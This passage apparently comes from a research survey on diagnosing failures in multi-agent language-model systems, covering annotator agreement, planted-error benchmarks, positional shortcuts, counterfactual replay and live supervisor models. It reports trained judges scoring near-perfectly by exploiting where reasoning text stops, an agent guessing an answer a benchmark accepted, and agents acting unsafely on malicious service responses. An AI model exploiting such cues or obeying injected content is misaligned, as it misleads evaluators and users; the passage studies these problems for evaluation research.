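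Suppose each annotator finds the right step with probability p, independently of the other, and they rarely agree on a wrong one. They would then agree in about p² of the runs, so 40.3% agreement puts p at roughly 0.63, and a single annotation would be wrong more than a third of the time. This matters because 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main round had only one annotation before the final review. If annotators tend to share the same misreadings, p could be even lower.

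For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent in the first round. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If annotators would disagree on 95% of runs by chance and actually disagree on 34%, alpha is 1 − 0.34/0.95, or 0.64. They would then choose the same step in 66% of runs, far more often than in LongRCA. But some versions of alpha count a near miss as partial agreement, and Chen and colleagues don't specify which version they used, so the exact agreement could be much lower.

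The two benchmarks also differ in too many other ways to compare directly. TraceElephant's three annotators had experience building and debugging such teams, and they looked for a different step. Its CaptainAgent and Magentic-One runs average 20 to 29 calls to a language model, while the median LongRCA run has 145 recorded steps, which gives annotators many more places to disagree.

TraceElephant's annotators then discussed uncertain cases until everyone agreed. In LongRCA, two experts resolved conflicting labels, and a final review removed 60 of 1,200 runs because the cause was still ambiguous, the label was invalid or the evidence was weak. Settling disagreements can correct an oversight, such as a log entry that one annotator missed, but it also produces unanimous labels when the evidence supports two answers. Removing ambiguous runs makes the remaining failures look clearer than ordinary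 ones. A second group would have to repeat the whole process independently to measure how reliable the final labels are.

Zhang and colleagues checked how much the disagreement affects comparisons between methods. They rescored the six methods in LongRCA 10,000 times, each time randomly picking one of the original human labels for each of the 294 runs. Their own method, RCTA, had the highest exact step accuracy every time, usually by 3.1 to 8.8 percentage points. The full ranking stayed the same in 98% of the draws for exact accuracy and in 72% for accuracy within five steps. A large lead can remain even when labels are noisy, but this test can't detect a bias that the annotators share.

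### Keeping several plausible answers

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have no single correct label. In their example, one analyst expects a team to start with a web search, while another thinks writing code is an equally acceptable start, so they attribute the same failure to different steps.

Their benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps both answers. It contains 169 runs by Magentic-One, averaging 33 steps, and 120 runs by teams that CaptainAgent assembled, averaging 8 steps. Three experts, hired through a freelance site after interviews and trial annotations, independently judged every step. When they considered a step a cause of the failure, they explained why and described what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours in total.

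Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. On average, each expert marked (3 × 16.2 + 2 × 27.8 + 56.1)/3, or 53.4%, of these steps, and two given experts both marked 16.2 + 27.8/3, or 25.5%. So if one expert marked a step, a given colleague also marked it about 48% of the time.

In and colleagues treat this disagreement as a difference in perspective, which is probably only partly right. They deliberately gave the experts no guidance on what perspective to take, so one could mark every slip and another only the decisive ones. In the hotel example, an expert who marks steps 2, 4, 6 and 8 and one who marks only step 6 may agree completely about what happened. But a step that only one of the three experts marked could also be a mistake the other two overlooked, or a false alarm, and MP-Bench can't distinguish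 these cases.

The benchmark ranks steps by how many experts marked them. The judge reads each run three times, and its list ranks steps by how many times it marked them. nDCG compares the two rankings. It divides the value of each step in the judge's list by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides the sum by the same total for the ideal list.

Suppose three experts marked step 6 of the hotel run, two marked step 4 and one marked step 8. If a step's value is its number of marks, the ideal order gives 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76. A judge that swaps steps 6 and 4 gets 2/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.39, for a score of 0.92. Under exact step accuracy, the same judge would score 0 because it put step 4 first. A steeper version of the measure values a step with m marks at 2ᵐ − 1, which gives more weight to steps that more experts marked and lowers the judge's score to 0.84.

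The table compares two versions of the measure on the Magentic-One runs and shows the steep version for the assembled teams.

| Judge | Magentic-One, top five, steep | Magentic-One, full list, linear | Assembled teams, top five, steep |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.440 | 0.571 | 0.789 |
| o3-mini | 0.437 | 0.444 | 0.394 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.431 | 0.496 | 0.676 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.425 | 0.541 | 0.703 |
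| GPT-5.1 | 0.375 | 0.553 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.294 | 0.389 | 0.668 |
| Random | 0.128 | 0.223 | 0.315 |

On the Magentic-One runs, o3-mini falls from second place to fifth and GPT-5.1 rises from fifth to second when the score covers the full list and gives more weight to steps that few experts marked. On the assembled teams, o3-mini comes last. A developer who wants the one step that everyone would blame might therefore choose a different judge than a developer who wants a complete list of steps that may be at fault.

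In and colleagues conclude that the near-random results on Who&When came from the benchmark's assumption of a single label rather than from weak models, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They tested mostly newer models with a measure that gives partial credit, and didn't report how the same answers would score against single labels. Newer models also do much better on Who&When even with its single labels. The advice to combine judges has better support. On Magentic-One, the best combination of three different models, with one reading each, scored 0.496, compared with 0.440 for the best single model with three readings.

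### Knowing the error by planting it

Researchers can plant an error instead of searching for one. *AgenTracer* (2025) took successful runs and corrupted one action in each, so the decisive error was "known by construction".

*Who&When Pro* (2026) applies this idea at a much larger scale. Its pipeline exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, adds an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes it commit an error at one step, and then lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the dataset keeps only the runs in which the planted error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 labelled failures from 26 benchmarks, including text and video tasks. The runs average 7.5 steps, and people reviewed 100 of them.

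There is a strong argument for calling the labels on planted errors causal, because the same beginning led to success without the error and to failure with it. Such a label almost automatically meets Who&When's definition of a decisive error. An annotator who only reads a natural failure can't know what would have happened otherwise.

A planted error can be wrongly labeled as the cause of a failure, because agents act partly at random and a run may fail for some other reason. Suppose researchers plant 1,000 errors, of which 300 always cause failure and 700 are harmless, but the agent fails 10% of the time anyway. They will keep the 370 runs that fail, and in 70 of these (19%) the planted error isn't the cause. Rerunning the agent several times from the same point without the error would show how often it fails regardless.

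Planting an error doesn't settle which definition to use either, because the steps before it can already contain mistakes, even if they come from a successful run. In Traverse, 44% of the solved software runs contained mistakes. If a judge reports an earlier mistake, it has found the first mistake but not the planted one.

Keeping only the failures also changes the kind of error in the dataset. *VERSE* (2026) planted 3,868 single faults in 297 solved runs, and only 1,382 (36%) made the run fail. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, likewise leaves recovered runs out of its localization score because they have no failure to explain. This is reasonable for scoring, but the judge is then tested only on errors that the agent couldn't overcome. Natural failures usually contain several mistakes, which may act together. In *VERSE*, planting two faults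 at once made 81% of runs fail, more than either fault did alone.

### What gives a planted error away

A planted error can also leave cues unrelated to why it was a mistake. *Auditing Failure Attribution* examines whether judges can score well by using such cues. Xu and Gao gave simple classifiers only part of each trace, such as the words of one step, to see whether this was enough to predict the label. They also moved or reworded the cue and checked whether a judge's answer changed. Finally, they scored judges on the runs where the simple classifier failed, and tested whether comparisons between methods depended on the mix of failures or the choice of measure.

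Two of the eight text-based systems in *Who&When Pro* record the agent's reasoning. For ALFAgent, which plays text games, Xu and Gao trained a basic word-based classifier to score each step without seeing the task or any other step. It picked the step with the planted error in all 311 of the 30-step runs. Without the reasoning text, its accuracy fell to 21.2%. On 3,276 runs by the other system, smolagents, the classifier was right 95.2% of the time from the reasoning alone (95% interval 94.3 to 96.0).

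ALFAgent's traces have an even simpler cue. The steps resumed after the planted error contain no reasoning, so choosing the last step with reasoning finds the error in 310 of 311 runs, without reading what any step says. CatchBench has a similar leak, in which one source always listed the necessary tool first.

General-purpose judges didn't seem to use this cue. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the errors, Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2% and o3 found 56.3%. Xu and Gao then filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text, so the reasoning no longer stopped at the error. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4.2 points (interval 0.0 to 8.4) and Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 9.0. None of their 361 correct answers moved to the new last step. Rewording the faulty step in 285 runs made almost no difference.

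The results were very different for judges trained on the labels. Two small Qwen models, each trained in two versions, scored 99.7% to 100% on the original traces, so a leaderboard would have ranked all four judges about 41 points above GPT-4.1. With the added text, the two versions of the smaller model lost 98 and 99 points, and those of the larger model lost 36 and 31. Before training, the larger model had lost only 4.5 points from the same text, so training had taught it to depend on where the reasoning stopped.

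This makes trained methods' high scores on *Who&When Pro* hard to interpret. In *RecordRoute* (2026), for example, a trained method found the right step in 88.5% of runs, compared with 62.3% for the best untrained open model. The method also had an advantage on TraceElephant's natural failures, so cues from planting can't fully explain its results.

Xu and Gao's evidence on wording covers only two systems, and their evidence on how judges respond to cues covers only ALFAgent. Some planted errors may also be legitimately obvious from a single step. In one run, the agent substituted a CD for a cellphone, which a careful reader might recognize as a mistake without the rest of the trace.

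### Natural failures can reverse the ranking

AFTraj's official test has 108 injected failures and 55 natural ones. A method reads each run turn by turn and has to raise an alarm at the first faulty turn. The table gives the share of failures in which the method chose the right turn.

| Method | All 163 | Natural | Injected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe on a model's internal activations | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
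| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| Classifier that reads only the current turn | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |

The simple classifier and GPT-4.1 are each correct on 82 runs overall, but only 36 of those runs are the same. The classifier leads by 17.6 points on injected failures (interval 4.0 to 31.5), while GPT-4.1 leads by 34.5 points on natural ones (15.4 to 52.0). The probe comes first overall only because injected failures make up 66.3% of the test. If that share fell below 63.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro would overtake the probe.

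Task type may explain part of this reversal. Every coding failure in the test is injected, while most failures on tasks AFTraj calls agentic are natural. Among the 68 agentic failures, the simple classifier's advantage on injected errors shrinks from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the interval includes zero.

A separate experiment used 468 agentic failures from the wider collection. On the 148 with planted errors, a classifier that used the words of each turn scored 64.2% (56.8 to 71.6), while one that used only features such as a turn's position, role and length scored 44.6% (36.5 to 52.7). The words evidently helped to reveal planted errors. On the 320 natural failures, the first classifier scored 58.1% and the second 63.1%. The words didn't help there, and a classifier could find most of the labelled errors without them.

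The choice of measure can also hide a difference in performance. In the Aegis benchmark, the task is to identify which agents were at fault in each of 600 conversations. Blaming every agent gives an F1 of 49.2%, about the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0% (interval for the difference −1.3 to +2.8 points). When an answer must name exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scores 20.7% and blaming every agent scores 1.5%.

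Naagarajan and Streif looked for positional shortcuts in 14 sets of runs and solutions from five benchmarks by comparing methods with rules that always choose the first, middle or last step. Only six of 30 comparisons showed a clear gain over the best rule after correction for multiple tests, and all six were for judges of mathematics solutions in ProcessBench. Some published methods for agents do beat such rules. On Who&When's assembled teams, always choosing the first step is right 15.9% of the time, and published scores range from 12.5% to 51.6%. The highest score therefore reflects real skill at predicting the labels, but the lowest is below what the first-step rule achieves without reading the run.

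In their own customer-service runs, a replay could confirm a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of 596 natural failures (11.1%). The other 530 labels follow a convention of marking where the agent gave up. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids such labels by scoring a diagnosis on whether the proposed correction makes the agent succeed.

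## Rerunning the agent with one step changed

A trace shows what an agent did, but not what it would have done if one step had been different. Counterfactual replay tests this. The software restores the run to its state just before a chosen step, replaces the action there and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times because agents act partly at random, then compares the success rate with that of a control in which the agent continues from the same point with the original action.

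In the earlier hotel example, the booking agent chose a non-refundable room at step 6 and a checker approved it. Suppose we rerun the task from that point 20 times with the choice unchanged. In 4 reruns, the checker notices the problem and the team ends up with a suitable room. When we change step 6 to choose a suitable room, 13 of 20 reruns succeed. The change raises the success rate from 20% to 65%, or by 45 percentage points (95% interval roughly 18 to 72). If the change made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 1% of the time.

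A single rerun is weak evidence of whether a correction works. At these rates, a good correction would fail its only test 35% of the time, and a useless one would pass 20% of the time. A developer who tried ten useless corrections once each would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one succeed. If the developer ran one continuation with a good correction and one without, the corrected run would succeed and the other fail only 52% of the time (0.65 × 0.8).

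Real agents are at least this erratic. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs by teams of agents and restarted each task three times with nothing changed. Of these 162 reruns, 85 failed, even though the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. When they restarted 536 failed runs up to three times each, 6.9% succeeded. In one of these, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. They still lacked the weather records, but they guessed 30% from general patterns and the benchmark accepted the answer.

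The agent also has to redo the later steps, because the old ones may not fit the changed step. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restored coding runs partway through and let either the same model or a different one continue. When a different model took over at the 30% point, about three quarters of the continuations diverged from the original run at the first action. Even with the same model at temperature zero, at least half eventually diverged.

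### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a causal model in which each step depends on the ones before it. A developer can force a different action, alter a tool's result, edit the agent's history or swap the model. In the basic test, which Shah calls resampling, the agent decides again from the same state with none of these changes. If new decisions at a step often avoid the failure, the outcome depended on what happened from that step onward.

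Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides to grant an improper refund and then issues it. The agent makes this wrong decision 60% of the time, and the other steps never affect whether it fails. Resampling the decision lowers the failure rate from 100% to 60%. Resampling the lookup has the same effect, because the agent then makes the decision again. Resampling the refund call changes nothing. Shah therefore blames the latest step with a statistically clear effect, which here is the decision, and calls it the point of commitment.

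A developer using this rule can wrongly blame a step that only had a chance to catch the mistake. If a checker would stop the refund one time in ten, resampling the checker also has an effect, and with enough reruns the developer will blame the checker instead of the decision. The method also misses a mistake that the agent makes every time, because resampling repeats it. In that case, the developer has to force a different action.

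Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a booking fails only if one agent picks a bad room and a second approves it, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when its step is resampled. If both original mistakes stay in place, the booking always fails. If one stays and the other step is resampled, it fails 30% of the time, and if both are resampled, 9%. The two mistakes together therefore account for 91 percentage points of failure. But resampling the first step also resamples the second, so it lowers the failure rate by 91 points, while resampling only the second lowers it by 70. These two effects add up to 161 points, more than the 91 that the mistakes account for together.

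Shapley values divide the 91 points without counting any of them twice. They average the effect of keeping a step's mistake over every order in which the mistakes could be put in place. In this example, each step gets

φ = ½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional step, so Shah's software estimates the values from a random sample of orders.

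Shah validated the method only on two artificial models with known answers. In the first, which had three steps, the method correctly identified the middle step as the one that determined the outcome. The second had the same structure as the booking example, and the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about zero for a third. These tests show that the calculations work, but not how well the method diagnoses real agents. The method can also miss faults within a step. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) studies failures in which software alters a command between the agent and the program that runs it, and a method that tests whole steps can't locate the alteration.

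### ReplayRCA: scoring a diagnosis by the rescue

Canale and Soulis use replay to test the models that make diagnoses. In ReplayRCA, a small "worker" model handles back-office tasks for a simulated online shop, such as compensating customers for late deliveries. A second model, the diagnoser, reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the shop, carries out that action and lets the worker continue five times. The score, called causal repair, is

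success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

The second term is the placebo. It replays the original action at the same step, also five times, so the diagnoser gets no credit for successes the worker would have had anyway. The placebo has to use the same step because the chance of recovery depends on where the replay starts. Replaying the worker's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. The software also removes or shortens free text in the replacement action, so the diagnoser can't send the worker instructions.

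The benchmark has 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps each. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the worker also failed at least one of two further attempts at the task, and if the worker rarely recovered when they replayed its first irreversible action. This makes the effect of a correction easier to measure but leaves out most one-off slips.

One run failed because of a missing or incomplete email to the customer. The diagnosers' corrections had very different effects.

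| Diagnoser | Step | Replacement | Successes with it | Successes with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Change a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

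Gemini chose a step next to the one most models chose, but its correction did harm, probably because the original refund had been right. An annotation-based score that accepts near misses would still have given Gemini credit. With only five continuations, even a difference of 5 of 5 against 1 of 5 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the averages over all 62 runs are much more informative than any single row.

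Across the 13 diagnosers, average causal repair ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7 (95% interval 40 to 63). None of the 78 pairwise differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, and Haiku scored 47.4 at that higher setting.

Always choosing the last step, which did well on some labelled datasets, did badly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last one. Agreement with other models also predicted repair poorly. GPT-6 Astra most often picked the step that the other diagnosers favoured, but came eighth in causal repair.

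### Rescuing a run before it fails

In a second test, the model acts as a live supervisor. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it receives only the run so far and may replace the pending action, at most once per run. Canale and Soulis added 25 successful runs to the 62 failures to measure false alarms. The table compares the models' causal repair on the failed runs in both tests.

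| Model | After the run | Live | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

These results measure whether an intervention improves the outcome, a question FAIL-Detect and SAFE left open. Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so the main difficulty was choosing an action and a moment that would help. False alarms did almost no damage, but they would matter more in ordinary use, where failures are rarer.

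GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower when it had to act live, the only significant difference between the two tests. It tended to intervene early and have the worker read a document or an order. The worker still had to make the later decision on its own and could repeat its mistake.

The results come from one simulated shop, and one worker model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis also tried to collect failures from a stronger worker, but 210 attempts produced none that met their criteria.

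### Why a repair need not reveal the cause

Suppose an agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or entering the right amount at step 40 could correct the outcome. ReplayRCA would credit both corrections, but only the first addresses why the agent got the amount wrong. Canale and Soulis accept this because an operator mainly needs a correction that works. A developer who wants to prevent the same mistake in future runs would learn more from the correction at step 5.

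Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in teams of agents in *DoVer*, where several different changes could each repair the same failure. Their method edits a plan or an instruction and resumes the run from there. It turned 18% to 28% of failed runs into successes on two sets of web and research tasks. The resumed runs confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed diagnoses, depending on the tasks, and left the rest undecided.

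A failed repair doesn't rule out a diagnosis either, because the run may contain a second fatal mistake. In ReplayRCA, runs with at least three kinds of error in the final result averaged 13.4 points of causal repair, compared with 73.5 for runs missing only a refund and a proper email. For five of the 62 runs, no model's correction ever succeeded.

### The case for requiring an experiment

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers need to run an experiment before claiming that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. Reading finished traces can show that two things occur together but not that one caused the other. The experiment should restore the agent's exact state, change only the part of the history in question and let the agent continue. A method that skips the experiment should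 at least have proved accurate on cases where researchers ran it.

For example, a researcher might claim that an agent failed because its own earlier errors misled it. To test this, the researcher could correct those errors in the text the agent reads and leave everything else unchanged. This measures only the effect of the text. If an error also deleted a folder, the folder would still be missing. To measure the error's full effect, the researcher would have to restore the run to a point before the deletion.

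Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example of how finished traces can mislead. In a set of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the unsafe actions followed malicious content in a response from an online service. But the malicious content was placed there in 84.6% of the tasks, so the first figure alone doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the kind of attack and behaviour, the data showed no clear difference between service responses and local files.

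They also had two language models sort 41 papers on agent failures, working from summaries. One model found only one paper that restored a working state partway through a run and let the same agent continue, and the other found three. These counts are rough because the summaries lacked detail and the papers were not a systematic sample. The evidence makes a good case for experiments, but it doesn't show how often diagnoses made without them are wrong.

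### When the restored run is not the same run

An experiment must also restore the saved state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times, with a fixed program in place of the language model. The five copies of each state always behaved the same as one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

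The cause was the random-number generator, which works like a long list that the program reads from top to bottom. The snapshot didn't record how far down the list the original run had read. Every copy started again at the top, so the copies matched one another but had different tool failures from the original run. Saving the position removed all the differences. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem, so at least one comparison has to be with the original run. Checking only the benchmark's final verdict would also have missed it, because the verdict was the same in every case.

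Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to restore 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for payments, music and messages. They reran the agents' recorded code from the start, once with the original settings and once with the random-number generator reset before every interaction. The number of runs they could restore depended on what had to match the original run.

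| What had to match | Original settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict | 70 | 70 |

Most of the mismatches under the original settings were small differences in the text of login tokens, the temporary keys an app issues when a user logs in. The databases usually still ended up the same. Ignoring these differences is reasonable when the software only repeats recorded code, but a live agent might react to them. In four other runs, the printed output matched but the databases differed.

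Hidden state can also matter when every check passes. One run passed the strictest check under both settings, but the original settings had produced 20 different login tokens, while the repeated resets had produced the same token each time. Liu and Lu then logged out of the current session and used the first token to add a playlist. This worked under the original settings, but under the repeated resets the logout had also cancelled the first token, and the app refused the request. A correction tested from that point could likewise succeed in one reconstruction and fail in the other.

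### Where replay is impossible or too costly

Live websites change between runs. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run, because the request came too soon after others. Copying the agent's whole computer doesn't solve this. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes snapshots that preserve even a browser's memory, but they have to close its network connections and can't guarantee that the run will continue the same way when outside services are involved. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, excludes the runs it couldn't rebuild, so its results may not apply to the least stable tasks.

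Other agents and people react to a changed action, so their recorded replies may answer a question the agent no longer asks. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, therefore generates new replies from its simulated users in every continuation. This makes the replay more realistic but adds another source of random variation, and averaging it out takes more continuations. A real customer can't repeat a conversation 20 times without remembering the earlier ones, but simulated customers make different mistakes from real ones.

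Runs with irreversible actions can be replayed only in a test environment. Restoring an agent's memory doesn't bring back money it has sent, and running 20 continuations could send the money 20 more times. Shah excludes real tools with side effects, and ReplayRCA simulates its refunds and emails.

Even in a safe environment, the number of continuations grows quickly. Testing every step of a 100-step run with 20 changed and 20 unchanged continuations per step would take 4,000 continuations. Smaller effects require more, and reliably detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40% takes about 80 of each kind. The ReplayRCA study ran 6,258 continuations in total and used 822 million input tokens.

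Snapshots save some of this work. *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) measured how long a coding agent took to recover from an interruption on short tasks. A first snapshot cut the average time from 201 seconds to 101, but a second one a step later saved no more time, because the agent worked out a solution again instead of repeating its old steps. The results varied so much that 5 of the 24 comparisons changed direction when the researchers repeated them.

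To reduce the number of continuations, a judge can first read the trace and propose a few steps to test. With three candidates, the number falls from 4,000 to 120. But replay can then test only the steps that the judge proposes.
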